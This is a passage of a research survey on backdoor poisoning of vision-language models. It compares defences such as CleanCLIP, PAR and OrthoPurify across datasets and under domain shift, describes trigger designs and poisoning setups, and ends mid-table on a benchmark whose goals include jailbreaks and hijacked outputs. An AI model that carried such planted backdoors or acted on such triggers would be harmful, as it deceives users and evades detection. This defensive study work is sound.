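| Patch | 10.5% | 29.3% | 2.5% |
| Faint overlay | 9.8% | 0.0% | 19.7% |
| Warping (WaNet) | 0.1% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| Clean-label patch | 11.1% | 6.0% | 0.0% |
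| Average ASR | 7.9% | 9.8% | 6.9% |
| Average clean accuracy | 18.5% | 15.1% | 15.1% |

The average ASRs are close, but the ASRs for individual attacks differ more. The COCO and SBU runs differed only in the cleaning set. Switching from COCO to SBU lowered the patch attack's ASR by 27 points and raised the overlay attack's by 20. Each figure seems to come from one run, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but no cleaning set was best against every attack.

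The CC3M column is harder to compare with the other two because Bansal and colleagues gave the copy loss eight times as much weight for COCO and SBU and used a learning rate 50 times as high. They attribute the 3-point drop in accuracy to the mismatch between the collections, but these training settings could also have caused it.

The size of the cleaning set mattered for only some triggers. After repair with 10,000 pairs from CC3M, the patch's ASR was still 53.0%. It was 50.3% with 50,000 pairs and 10.5% with 100,000. WaNet's ASR was below 0.2% at all three sizes. If the number of passes through the data stayed at the usual ten, the smallest set also gave the model only a tenth as much training as the largest, so the patch result doesn't show that more varied data lowered the ASR.

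A defender might have labelled images instead of captioned ones. Bansal and colleagues trained the image encoder as an ordinary classifier on 50,000 labelled ImageNet images, which brought the ASR to 0.2% or less for all four attacks and raised accuracy to about 41%. Training on even 5,000 images brought the ASR to zero, but accuracy was under 13%.

These zeros may overstate the repair, because ASR can depend on the classifier. Carlini and Terzis found that a backdoor can work under zero-shot classification but fail with a trained classifier on the same embeddings. The embeddings also suggest that some of the backdoor remained. Adding the overlay to an image moved its embedding by 0.71 on average after this training, compared with 0.57 after CleanCLIP, which had a higher ASR, and 0.4 in a never-poisoned model.

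### Models that resist repair

In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) asked whether CleanCLIP's success depends on how the poisoned model was trained. They trained CLIP models from scratch on CC3M and on CC6M, a subset of 6 million pairs from CC12M. On each dataset, they trained one model with the matching loss alone and another with the copy loss added, a common way to improve accuracy. The patch had an ASR above 99% in all four models.

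They then ran CleanCLIP with 100,000 clean pairs and looked for the most accurate version of each model with an ASR of 5% or less.

| Training pool | Loss in original training | Accuracy before repair | Accuracy after repair | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC3M | matching | 16.0% | 16.5% | +3% |
| CC3M | matching and copy | 17.0% | 14.2% | −17% |
| CC6M | matching | 23.8% | 24.0% | +1% |
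| CC6M | matching and copy | 23.9% | 13.1% | −45% |

With the matching loss alone, the repair did not reduce accuracy on either pool. When the copy loss was added, the repair reduced accuracy substantially on both, so the training objective had a larger effect than the dataset. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the models with the copy loss were trained on batches half the size.

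The pool may matter more when the model is hard to repair, since the relative loss was 45% on CC6M and 17% on CC3M. However, CC6M also comes from a different collection than CC3M, is twice as large, and contained 3,000 poisoned pairs instead of 1,500 at the same poisoning rate.

CleanCLIP may fail on these models because it reuses a loss they were already trained with. Verma and colleagues tested this idea by adding a third loss that sorts images into groups, and the repair still failed. They also tried doubling the cleaning set, training for five times as long and giving the copy loss more weight. Each change helped a little, but none removed the backdoor without a large drop in accuracy. A defender therefore can't rely on more clean data to make a failing repair work.

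When the starting model was OpenAI's CLIP, the repair substantially reduced accuracy even without the copy loss. After Verma and colleagues poisoned that model with CC6M, it lost 17% of its accuracy, or about 10 points, when they brought the ASR down to 5%. When they added the copy loss during poisoning, it lost 33% of its accuracy in the repair.

### Knowing when to stop

Verma and colleagues measured the ASR after every pass through the cleaning data, for 20 passes at up to 14 learning rates, so they could choose the best of up to 280 versions of a model. A real defender doesn't know the trigger and can't measure the ASR, so these results show the most CleanCLIP could achieve with perfect selection.

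Choosing when to stop training hardly matters for the CC6M model trained with the matching loss alone. In the three runs that Verma and colleagues plot, the ASR fell smoothly while accuracy stayed high, so a defender could train for as long as the budget allowed and keep the final version. With the copy loss added, the best version appeared partway through training. Further training could lower accuracy and raise the ASR again, and the defender would have no way to tell when to stop.

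### When the cleaning set contains poison

In another experiment, Verma and colleagues left five poisoned pairs among the 100,000 in the cleaning set. A random sample of that size from their poisoned pool would contain about 50, so five is roughly how many would remain after a filter had caught 90% of them.

The five pairs were enough to spoil the repair. For models trained with the matching loss alone, the versions that kept their accuracy had an ASR of 30% to 50%. The CC6M model with the added copy loss reached an ASR of 5% only after losing about 80% of its accuracy, and the corresponding CC3M model's ASR never fell below 90%. Over 20 passes, the five pairs appear 100 times in total, which is probably enough to reinforce a link the model has already learned.

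The repair method PAR seems to tolerate leftover poison better than the method in Verma and colleagues' test. *Perturb and Recover* reports a test with 50 poisoned images among 250,000 pairs, four times the share in Verma and colleagues' test. PAR reduced the ASR from 95.6% to 10.7%, compared with 0.1% when the cleaning set had no poison. But the trigger was an overlay of faint stripes, one of the easiest for PAR to remove, and the model was OpenAI's CLIP with a backdoor added later. Testing both methods on the same poisoned model would show which tolerates leftover poison better.

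Unaltered web data may not be safe either, since a random sample of 100,000 pairs from CC3M would include about 35 with birthday cakes, which seem to act as an accidental trigger.

A defender with no trusted data could try to extract a clean subset from the poisoned pool. Metasift does this for image classifiers, but Abad and colleagues reran it and found that it doesn't work on every dataset.

### When the alterations resemble the trigger

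CleanCLIP's altered images are also data that the defender supplies, and they can make a test too easy. The copy loss trains the model to give a picture and its altered copy similar embeddings. If the alteration resembles the trigger, the model learns directly to ignore the trigger, and the test partly measures how well the defender guessed what the trigger looks like.

*Perturb and Recover* tests this by replacing the random noise in standard triggers with stripes, triangles or the word "Watermarked". The model was OpenAI's CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder, and the cleaning set had 250,000 image-text pairs from CC3M. The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) on ImageNet.

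| Trigger | Undefended | After CleanCLIP | After PAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise patch | 99.2% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
| Striped patch | 99.8% | 62.3% | 42.4% |
| Noise overlay | 99.4% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| Striped overlay | 95.6% | 61.8% | 0.1% |
| Triangle overlay | 85.7% | 48.7% | 10.3% |
| "Watermarked" overlay | 95.6% | 42.4% | 18.1% |

Elsewhere the paper gives 14.2% for CleanCLIP on the noise patch. CleanCLIP does much worse on every patterned trigger than on noise, although the cleaning pairs are the same. The paper suggests this is because AutoAugment, which CleanCLIP uses to alter images, probably includes random noise. That is doubtful as stated, because PyTorch's version of AutoAugment mostly rotates, shears and recolours images.

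In a further experiment, the altered images included stripes, as if the defender knew that trigger in advance. CleanCLIP's ASR fell from 61.8% to 0.1% on the striped overlay, but only from 42.4% to 34.6% on the "Watermarked" overlay.

PAR relies less on alterations. To push the embeddings away from their poisoned positions, it compares them with those from a frozen copy of the poisoned model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PAR}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}}-\tfrac{1}{2}\left(S_I+S_T\right),\qquad S_I=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\lVert I_j-I_j^{P}\rVert^2$$

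Here I_j is the image's current embedding, I_j^P is its embedding in the poisoned copy, and S_T is the same average for captions. Each S drops out of the loss once it exceeds 2.15, when the new embeddings are on average slightly more than a right angle from the old ones. The matching loss then restores the model's ordinary abilities.

Distance alone doesn't guarantee that the backdoor is gone. The model could satisfy the loss by rotating all its image and caption embeddings together, which would leave every similarity unchanged. The low ASRs suggest that training usually makes the backdoor ineffective, but the 42.4% ASR on the striped patch shows that it doesn't always.

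PAR also has the problem it exposes. During the repair, it adds random noise to half the images and cuts small patches out of half. Against the striped overlay, the ASR after repair was 18.7% with patch cutting alone, 0.2% with noise alone and 0.1% with both. The noise obscures the faint stripes, so PAR's near-perfect score on this trigger is partly due to a well-chosen alteration. A striped patch is too strong for the noise to obscure, which may be why PAR does much worse on it.

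The gap between noise and stripes also depends on the training settings. At learning rates of 1e-5, 2e-5 and 3e-5, CleanCLIP's ASR on the striped patch was 89.1%, 62.3% and 16.8%, while clean accuracy was 55.5%, 53.0% and 49.8%. Increasing the weight of the copy loss, even to 1,000, hardly changed the ASR. *Perturb and Recover* concludes that CleanCLIP removes this backdoor by moving the model far from its starting point, and that the copy loss contributes little. Bansal and colleagues had found that increasing this weight did lower the ASR, but they tested it on a noise overlay.

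### Real and synthetic cleaning pairs

Checking 250,000 web pairs for poison would take a lot of work, so *Perturb and Recover* also tries artificial pairs from SynthCLIP, a dataset of captions and images that a text-to-image model generated from those captions. These tests apply PAR to a CLIP model whose image encoder is a transformer, ViT-B/32.

| Cleaning set | Striped patch: accuracy | Striped patch: ASR | "Watermarked": accuracy | "Watermarked": ASR |
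|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 real pairs | 54.4% | 50.1% | 56.1% | 37.3% |
| 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0% | 15.9% | 49.5% | 5.9% |
| 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0% | 3.7% | 49.3% | 5.2% |

Synthetic pairs removed much more of the backdoor but lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 4 to 7 points. They barely lowered performance on COCO retrieval, possibly because the synthetic captions describe their images better.

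A fairer comparison would hold accuracy equal, because a defender can lower ASR by giving up accuracy. With real pairs and a higher threshold, PAR's accuracy on the striped patch fell to 52.3% and its ASR was still 40.6%. This suggests that synthetic pairs work better on this model. But on the ResNet-50 model, real and synthetic pairs gave similar trade-offs, with slightly lower accuracy for synthetic pairs. Synthetic data therefore looks like a workable substitute for real data in PAR, but there is no comparable test with CleanCLIP. A defender who uses synthetic pairs also has to trust the model that generated them.

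### CleanCLIP's results across papers

Several papers have tested CleanCLIP against similar attacks. One of them, *CleanerCLIP* (Xun, Liang and colleagues, 2024), extends the method with deliberately wrong captions. All the tests in the table used a ResNet-50 image encoder and "banana" as the target. The table gives accuracy before and after the repair for the patch attack, and its last four columns give the ASR remaining after CleanCLIP.

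| Paper | Starting model and poisoned pool | Cleaning set | Accuracy | Noise patch | Noise overlay | WaNet | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bansal and colleagues | none; 3 million CC3M pairs | 100,000 CC3M pairs | 19.1% → 18.1% | 10.5% | 9.8% | 0.1% | – |
| Bansal and colleagues | OpenAI's CLIP; 500,000 CC3M pairs | 250,000 CC3M pairs | 58.4% → 57% | 17% | – | – | – |
| Xun and colleagues | OpenAI's CLIP; 500,000 CC3M pairs | 500,000 CC3M pairs | 59.3% → 52.6% | 1.9% | 13.3% | 0.5% | 69.9% |
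| *Neural Antidote* | OpenAI's CLIP; 500,000 CC3M pairs | apparently 16,000 ImageNet images | 58.8% → 57.8% | 19.4% | 8.1% | 26.5% | 94.4% |
| *Perturb and Recover* | OpenAI's CLIP; 400,000 CC3M pairs | 250,000 CC3M pairs | 57.5% → 53.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 0.0% | 40.1% |

The cleaning set could explain some of these differences. Xun and colleagues start from the same model as *Neural Antidote* and poison it with the same number of pairs, but the two papers' cleaning sets differ in size and source. The ASR on WaNet is 0.5% in one paper and 26.5% in the other. Size alone probably doesn't explain this gap, because Bansal and colleagues removed WaNet with only 10,000 CC3M pairs, though from a much weaker model.

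How hard each group trained the model could instead explain the differences. Among the four tests that start from OpenAI's CLIP, the noise patch's ASR falls steadily as the loss of accuracy grows. *Neural Antidote* reports a 1-point loss of accuracy and an ASR of 19.4%, while Xun and colleagues report a loss of nearly 7 points and an ASR of 1.9%. The overlay results don't follow this pattern, so the loss of accuracy can't explain all the results.

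Tests of CleanCLIP against BadCLIP show how much a defence's settings alone can change the result. *Perturb and Recover* used the poisoned model released with BadCLIP. With the settings from the BadCLIP paper, CleanCLIP had left an ASR of 89.6% at 54.0% accuracy. With better settings, found in a short search, it left 40.1% at 53.8%. That 49.5-point difference is larger than most gaps between papers in the table.

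The poisoned pool also affects how well a defence works. Bansal and colleagues put 1,500 poisoned pairs into pools of 3 million, 1.5 million and 500,000, and after CleanCLIP the ASRs were 7.7%, 10.9% and 24.7%. The smaller pools had higher poisoning rates and gave the model less to learn from, so either could explain the higher ASRs. The tests on OpenAI's CLIP had poisoning rates of 0.3% to 0.5%, at least six times the 0.05% in the first row.

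Sometimes the added copy loss makes almost no difference. When Xun and colleagues trained on clean pairs with the matching loss alone, WaNet's ASR fell from 91.8% to 0.6%, almost the same as with CleanCLIP. The same kind of training left it at 48.5% in *Neural Antidote* and at 98.0% on Bansal and colleagues' weak model.

Xun and colleagues' cleaning set may have been unusually helpful. They use one name, CC500K, for both the pool they poisoned and the clean data for the repair. If these are the same pairs, the cleaning set included the original versions of the 1,500 poisoned images with their true captions. *Perturb and Recover* avoids this overlap by cleaning with different pairs, although they still come from CC3M. COCO, SBU Captions and ImageNet are further from the poisoned pool, but they too consist largely of everyday photographs. A hospital with only X-rays, or a shop with only product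 pictures, would be repairing CLIP with data unlike any of these.

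## Do results hold when the test data differ from the training data?

Researchers usually test a defence on photographs much like the ones the attacker poisoned, but users may give the model drawings, X-rays or pictures from a car's camera. Domain shift is a difference in style, subject or wording between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. It can make a defence less effective, but it can also stop the trigger from working, in which case the attack success rate (ASR) is low whether or not the defence had any effect.

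### Creating a controlled shift

The most detailed study of this problem is *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models from Domain Shift*, which covers generative models. Liang and colleagues consider an attacker who releases a training set of images, questions and answers, some of them poisoned. Someone else then fine-tunes a model on it and uses the model on images the attacker has never seen.

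To control how far the two kinds of data differ, they altered the attacker's training set and kept the test photographs as they were. They started from LADD, a set of image-captioning instructions, and made six versions of it:

- Two have restyled images. The image generator Stable Diffusion redrew each picture at medium strength, which kept some of the original. The "Expressionism" version has vivid colours and simplified forms, and the "Realism" version has cold, muted colours and fine detail.
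- Two have rewritten questions, which the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo made either shorter or more detailed.
- Two have rewritten answers. The same language model cut them to 20 words at most or made them at least 100 words longer.

To measure each shift, Liang and colleagues computed how similar CLIP's embeddings of the image and the text were for every pair. They then compared the original and altered sets using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

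$$D=\max_s\left|F_{\text{original}}(s)-F_{\text{altered}}(s)\right|$$

Here F(s) is the share of pairs with a similarity of s or less. D is 0 if the similarities follow the same distribution in both sets and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The six values ranged from 0.137 to 0.604. Liang and colleagues describe the image shifts as the largest and the answer shifts as the smallest.

This statistic reflects only how well images and texts match. D could stay near zero even if someone replaced every photograph of a car with a photograph of a dog, as long as the new captions were just as accurate.

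The study includes ten attacks:

| Attack | Place | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | image | a small patch of noise at a random position |
| Blended | image | a faint layer of noise over the whole picture |
| LowFrequency | image | a faint change to the picture's coarse patterns |
| WaNet | image | slight warping |
| InputAware | image | a pattern computed separately for each picture |
| DualKey | image and question | an optimised patch together with special words |
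| TextBadNets | question | meaningless letter pairs such as "cf" |
| AddSent | question | the phrase "I view films" |
| StyleBkd | question | rewording in the style of Shakespeare |
| GCG | question | a string of symbols found by automated search |

The target was an answer that mentions a banana. The main model was OpenFlamingo, and the poisoning rate in the shift experiments was 5%.

### COCO and Flickr30K are close relatives

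Liang and colleagues first trained models on the unaltered set and tested them on COCO and Flickr30K. The choice of test set hardly mattered. The Blended attack, for example, had an attack success rate of 97.62% on COCO and 99.50% on Flickr30K.

Results on COCO and Flickr30K differ more when very little of the training data is poisoned. Liang and colleagues also ran tests with a larger training set of 350,000 examples and poisoning rates as low as 0.2%. At that rate, according to the paper's supplementary material, BadNets succeeded on 81.32% of triggered COCO images and 64.93% of triggered Flickr30K images. LowFrequency succeeded more often on Flickr30K (96.25%) than on COCO (76.52%).

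Both collections consist of everyday photographs with captions written by people. Testing a defence on both is a useful check, but success on the second adds little evidence that the defence would work on drawings or medical scans.

### Restyled training images

Restyling the training images had a much larger effect. The table shows the ASR on ordinary photographs for models that Liang and colleagues trained only on restyled images.

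| Attack | Expressionism, tested on COCO | Expressionism, tested on Flickr30K | Realism, tested on COCO | Realism, tested on Flickr30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 7.68% | 12.60% | 14.32% | 22.50% |
| Blended | 99.20% | 98.70% | 98.42% | 96.90% |
| LowFrequency | 51.48% | 59.20% | 1.00% | 0.10% |
| WaNet | 0.84% | 0.20% | 0.86% | 0.50% |
| InputAware | 32.70% | 7.90% | 7.50% | 8.90% |
| DualKey | 97.36% | 96.90% | 39.94% | 48.60% |

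The shift between training and test data stopped the BadNets backdoor from working but did not affect Blended, although both attacks use a fixed noise pattern. Ordinary captioning was only slightly worse, with the BadNets models scoring about 83 on CIDEr on COCO, compared with about 87 for models trained on unaltered images. It was therefore hard to tell from these scores that the backdoor had stopped working.

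Liang and colleagues attribute the lower success rates under Realism to a larger mismatch with ordinary photographs, but their own measurements don't support this well. The two largest values of D, which they say belong to the image sets, are 0.604 and 0.597, so the two styles are about equally far from the original by that measure.

Liang and colleagues mapped which parts of a picture influenced the model and found that the BadNets patch still worked on restyled images. On ordinary photographs, the patch had some influence, but the rest of the scene had more. A test on COCO would therefore make this model look nearly harmless, even though an attacker could still succeed by submitting a restyled picture with the patch.

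Restyling with an image generator is an unusual kind of shift, so the supplement also reports a test with noise, motion blur, changed brightness and artificial snow. Under these conditions, the ASR was 95% to 100% for Blended, 22% to 24% for InputAware and 3% to 50% for LowFrequency. Large differences between attacks therefore also occur without restyling.

An attacker can also design a trigger to keep working when the domain shifts. Liang and colleagues' own attack, MABA, puts semi-transparent yellow ovals over the parts of a picture that matter most to the answer. On average across three models and both styles, it held up better than BadNets but not as well as plain Blended. A defence test under domain shift should therefore include Blended or an equally robust attack, because many of the other attacks may fail even without a defence.

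### A few ordinary photographs restore the backdoor

In another experiment, Liang and colleagues mixed restyled and original images in different proportions. These are some of the ASRs on COCO:

| Share of training images restyled | BadNets, Expressionism | BadNets, Realism | WaNet, Expressionism | DualKey, Realism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 99.52% | 99.50% | 83.18% | 29.14% |
| 60% | 99.22% | 93.76% | 45.22% | 16.92% |
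| 80% | 98.58% | 91.30% | 11.40% | 91.20% |
| 90% | 92.63% | 85.96% | 3.38% | 60.02% |
| 98% | 87.56% | 44.50% | 0.98% | 1.24% |
| 100% | 7.68% | 14.32% | 0.84% | 39.94% |

With Expressionism, keeping 2% of the original images raised the success rate of the BadNets attack from 7.68% to 87.56%. If the poisoned examples were spread evenly, only about one training example in 1,000 was an ordinary photograph with the patch on it. That was apparently enough for the model to learn to respond to the patch in photographs too.

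A small overlap between training and test data can therefore hide the effect of a shift. Web collections such as CC3M contain many kinds of images, so testers would need to check that the training pool has nothing similar before calling a test set "new". WaNet was an exception, as its ASR had already fallen to 11.40% when a fifth of the images were originals.

The DualKey column suggests that the results are noisy. Its ASR rises to 91.20%, drops to 1.24% and recovers to 39.94%, which no simple account of domain shift would predict. The paper gives one figure per setting and doesn't report the spread between training runs, so small differences elsewhere in the table may not mean much.

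### A score for surviving a shift

To summarise such results, Liang and colleagues define a generalisation score, ASR-G. The published formula is

$$\text{ASR-G}=\min\left[1+\frac{\text{ASR}_k-\text{ASR}_t}{\max(\text{ASR}_k,\text{ASR}_t)},\;1\right]$$

where ASR_k is the success rate on the attacker's data and ASR_t is the success rate on the user's data. A score near 1 is supposed to mean that the attack survives the shift.

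The formula can't be right as printed. If an attack does better on the attacker's data, the fraction is positive, the sum is above 1, and the cap brings it back to exactly 1. An attack that fell from 99% to zero would get a perfect score. The published scores fit a different formula, which results from swapping the two terms in the numerator:

$$\text{ASR-G}=\min\left[\frac{\text{ASR}_t}{\text{ASR}_k},\;1\right]$$

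We can check this using InputAware's results on Flickr30K (partly from the paper and partly from the supplement). After training with short answers, its ASR was 26.11% and its score 0.54, which implies a baseline of about 26.11/0.54 = 48.4%. The last two columns show the results of both formulas with that baseline.

| Training data | ASR | Published score | Formula as printed | Capped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
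| Expressionism images | 7.90% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| Realism images | 8.90% | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| Short answers | 26.11% | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Long answers | 78.81% | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |

The published scores all match the capped ratio, not the printed formula. The same baseline fits all four training sets, so it is probably the attack success rate (ASR) of a model trained on the unaltered set and tested on the same photographs, although the definition refers to the attacker's data.

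At least one published score looks like a misprint. With more detailed questions, StyleBkd had an ASR of 13.44% on Flickr30K and a published score of 0.01, but its other results imply a score of about 0.53. The supplement cites the 0.01 as evidence that StyleBkd is very sensitive to wording.

Even when computed correctly, the score measures how much of an attack's success remains when the test data change, not how dangerous the attack is. With shorter questions, StyleBkd scored 0.93 on Flickr30K but succeeded only 23.52% of the time, because its success rate was already low with the original questions.

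### Longer and shorter text

Rewording the questions had little effect on most text triggers. On Flickr30K, AddSent, TextBadNets and GCG all kept an ASR of about 97% or more. Liang and colleagues suggest that GCG's odd symbols work so well because they are rare in the training data, which makes them easy for a model to detect however the rest of the question is worded.

Changing the answers mostly raised the attack success rate (ASR). Liang and colleagues propose that the rewritten answers made the models rely less on the ordinary content of a picture, which gave the trigger more influence. Their evidence, changes in CLIP's image-text similarity scores, is indirect.

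The increase wasn't universal. InputAware's ASR on Flickr30K rose from about 48% to 78.81% with long answers but fell to 26.11% with short ones. On COCO, however, short answers made the same attack noticeably more successful. So COCO and Flickr30K are not always interchangeable, even though they gave similar results in the simpler comparison.

### When the shift has already disabled the attack

These experiments matter for defences because a tester could mistake the effect of a data shift for the effect of a defence. Suppose a defence leaves an ASR of 5% on COCO for two models trained on Expressionism images, one attacked with Blended and the other with BadNets. Without the defence, the ASR was 99.20% for Blended and 7.68% for BadNets, so the defence greatly reduced the first but may have had almost no effect on the second. A table that gave only the ASR after the defence would make it look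 equally successful against both attacks.

A tester therefore needs to report the undefended ASR separately on every test set. An undefended ASR of 99% on the training domain doesn't establish the ASR on another domain. If the undefended ASR on the new data is close to that of a never-poisoned model, the test contains no working attack and can't show whether the defence works. The tester could then switch to a trigger that survives the shift, or put the trigger on images in the attacker's style to see whether the backdoor is still there.

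Liang and colleagues did not test any established defence under domain shift, but in the supplement they tried one precaution, limiting how many of the model's parameters fine-tuning can change. With only 3 million adjustable parameters in LLaVA, another generative model, no attack had an ASR above 3.2%. OpenFlamingo had about 1 billion adjustable parameters in the main experiments.

That comparison doesn't include a LLaVA model with more adjustable parameters, so the low ASR could come from the model or from the training settings. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted six backdoors in a version of LLaVA by training only its adapter, the small part that connects the image encoder to the language model. The attacks succeeded on 82% to 100% of triggered COCO images. They used poisoning rates of at least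 10%, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other, but limiting the fine-tuning is not a reliable defence by itself.

### Poison from a different dataset

Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Backdooring Vision-Language Models with Out-of-Distribution Data*, studied an attacker who has a trained model but not its training data. The attacker takes 3,000 image-text pairs from another public dataset, makes a poisoned copy of each and trains the model further on all 6,000. They poisoned models with COCO pairs and tested them on Flickr8K and Flickr30K, then poisoned others with Flickr8K pairs and tested them on COCO. For question answering, they did the same with OK-VQA and VQAv2.

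The VLOOD attack adds two terms to the training loss. One keeps the model's output on clean images close to the original model's, and the other keeps the rest of a triggered caption accurate. VLOOD also adjusts the balance between clean and poisoned examples during training. Its attack success rate was between 97.7% and 99.9% on all five test sets.

Plain BadNets also had an ASR of at least 99%, but it damaged the model. On Flickr8K, the model's CIDEr score on clean images fell from 113.5 to 50.0, while VLOOD scored 115.0. On COCO, the BadNets model inserted the attacker's phrase into 32.8% of captions for images without a trigger. A user would probably notice these faults. Here the change of dataset affected the model's ordinary behaviour, whereas in Liang and colleagues' experiments it affected the ASR.

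Several differences could explain why BadNets still worked under one shift but not the other. Half of Lyu and colleagues' training examples carried the trigger, compared with 5% in the restyling experiments. Their datasets also consist of everyday photographs, so their shift was probably smaller.

Lyu and colleagues tested two filters, Spectral Signatures and Beatrix, against the VLOOD attack on Flickr8K. Both filters failed, leaving the attack success rate at 99.9%, the same as with no defence. Beatrix found only 3.57% of the poisoned examples. This failure may have little to do with the change of dataset, because Beatrix searches class by class and captions have no classes. A run with poison from the original dataset would have shown whether the change made any difference.

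### When training and test data change together

Papers often report results on several datasets, but these results don't test domain shift if each model is trained and tested on the same dataset. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* reports an attack success rate for BadNets of 70.9% on Flickr8K and 94.7% on COCO. Each model was trained on the dataset used to test it, and COCO has about 19 times as many training pairs as Flickr8K, so the gap could come from either the training data or the test images.

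Which dataset is harder to attack also depends on the model. The figures above are for BLIP-2. On LLaVA the order reverses, with 99.6% on Flickr8K and 55.5% on COCO.

The same paper does test one attack across datasets, using an ordinary object or feature in the scene, such as a dog or snow, as the trigger. When the researchers trained BLIP-2 on COCO, the ASR on the two Flickr collections was between 83.6% and 100% for eight triggers. When they trained it on Flickr8K and tested it on COCO, the ASR was between 45.2% and 100% for ten triggers. As the paper also suggests, a larger and more varied training set seems to produce a backdoor that carries over better to other datasets.

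Some of that range is probably due to chance, because few test images contain any particular trigger strongly enough to count. With 30 such images, the paper's example, the sampling error on an ASR of 75% would be about 8 percentage points.

The paper also tests a defence on all three captioning datasets. It uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each image, to remove fine detail before the image reaches the model. This sharply reduced the success of attacks with artificial triggers on every dataset, but the attack that used real objects kept working because an object such as a dog is still recognisable after reconstruction. The agreement across datasets is encouraging, but all three contain everyday photographs, and an autoencoder that reconstructs those well might distort an X-ray.

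### The same defence on two benchmarks

Yang and colleagues report the undefended ASR in every main comparison, so readers can see how much a defence's result depends on the benchmark. They compared several repair methods for LLaVA on COCO captions and VQAv2 questions. Fine-Pruning removes neurons that are mostly inactive on clean data and then retrains the model. CLP removes parts of the network with unusually large weights. ISSBA is an attack that hides a different invisible pattern in each image, and TrojVLM inserts the attacker's phrase into an otherwise normal answer.

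| Attack | Defence | COCO: ASR before | COCO: ASR after | VQAv2: ASR before | VQAv2: ASR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSBA | CLP | 98.44% | 2.93% | 99.22% | 92.19% |
| ISSBA | Fine-Pruning | 98.44% | 16.99% | 99.22% | 89.45% |
| TrojVLM | Fine-Pruning | 100.00% | 3.71% | 99.80% | 69.92% |
| BadNets | CLP | 99.41% | 59.77% | 92.29% | 4.10% |

Every attack worked at least 92% of the time before the repair, so a failed attack can't explain the low figures. CLP looks excellent against ISSBA on COCO but nearly useless on VQAv2. Against BadNets it does much better on VQAv2, so neither benchmark is harder in every case. The training data, the task and some of the poisoning rates changed along with the test set, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of domain shift. It does show that a good result on one benchmark is poor evidence of how a defence will do on another, even when both use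 everyday photographs.

Yang and colleagues' own method, OrthoPurify, did better. The defender briefly trains the original public model on 64 clean examples and records the main directions in which its weights move. Any main direction of change in the suspect model that differs from those by more than 50 degrees counts as part of the backdoor. The defender then removes it:

$$W_{\text{repaired}}=W_{\text{suspect}}-\Delta W\,D\,D^{\top}$$

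ΔW is the difference between the suspect and original weights, and the columns of D are the suspicious directions. The defence reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0% for all six attacks on both benchmarks and two models. It also worked in a smaller test with clean examples from other datasets.

These results are strong, but Yang and colleagues didn't test whether OrthoPurify can remove a backdoor planted with data from another dataset, which is the shift that matters most here. VLOOD was one of the six attacks, but they drew its poisoned examples from the same training set as the clean ones.

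Backdoors in the image encoder may be less sensitive to changes in test data, because the trigger distorts the image's embedding before the rest of the model uses it. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack in Self-Supervised Learning Vision Encoders* (2025) describes one that simply makes LLaVA fail, reducing its scores to nearly zero on two captioning and three question-answering benchmarks, for example from 77.6 to 0.5 on VQAv2. Yang and colleagues tested OrthoPurify against an attack from that paper and reduced the ASR from 96.88% to 6.84%. An unpoisoned model gave the target output 2.73% of the time, so the defence removed most of the backdoor's effect. Testing the defence on all five benchmarks would be more informative.

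### Medicine, driving and satellite images

*BAPLe++* (2026) tests defences on medical images, covering four medical models and six datasets of chest X-rays and tissue samples. It concerns backdoors in learned prompts, which are small trained additions that adapt a model to a task. The paper's defence, DePLe, reduced the attacks' success more consistently than simple alterations to the input images did, and it largely preserved accuracy on clean images.

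This is good evidence that a defence can work outside everyday photographs, but weaker evidence about methods such as CleanCLIP, which repair a model's own weights. The paper also finds that backdoored prompts often keep working when someone moves them to another medical model, though this depends on the dataset and the direction of the move. Results from testing a defence on one hospital's X-rays may therefore not hold for tissue samples, or even for the same X-rays with a different model.

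*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes hidden backdoors in driving models as largely unexplored. Its trigger is graffiti, which is a normal part of a street scene. The autoencoder test suggests that defences that remove artificial patches may not work against such triggers.

The general-purpose studies offer little guidance on satellite images, because Liang and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all measured their main results on everyday photographs. Satellite images differ from these in viewpoint, scale and subject. A defender would need to measure the undefended model's ASR on satellite images before drawing any conclusion from a low ASR after a repair.

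## Do captioning and question-answering scores measure the right things?

Tests of generative models usually report a caption score or question-answering accuracy as evidence that a defence has left the model useful. The construct validity of these scores (whether they measure usefulness) is uncertain, because a model can get a higher caption score by learning the wording of a benchmark's captions, and it can answer many questions about images correctly without seeing the images. The attack success rate (ASR) is also harder to define when the output is free text instead of a label.

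### Five kinds of backdoor in one benchmark

*BackdoorVLM* (2025) is a benchmark of attacks on two generative models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The 20,000 clean training examples are captions from COCO, questions and answers from VQAv2, and dialogues about images from LLaVA-Instruct. In the main experiments, the attacker adds about 200 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of roughly 1%. Fine-tuning changes the language model and the adapter, but not the image encoder.

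The attacker has one of five goals:

- Targeted refusal makes the model reply with a fixed refusal.
- Malicious injection adds the attacker's sentence to the end of a normal answer.
- A jailbreak makes the model comply with harmful requests.
- Concept substitution makes the model call one thing another, in this case a car a banana.
- Perceptual hijack makes the model describe a different picture, in this case the Mona Lisa.

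Three of the twelve attacks use text triggers, five use image triggers and four combine the two. The table gives the ASR of five of them on LLaVA.

| Trigger | Refusal | Injection | Jailbreak | Substitution | Hijack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
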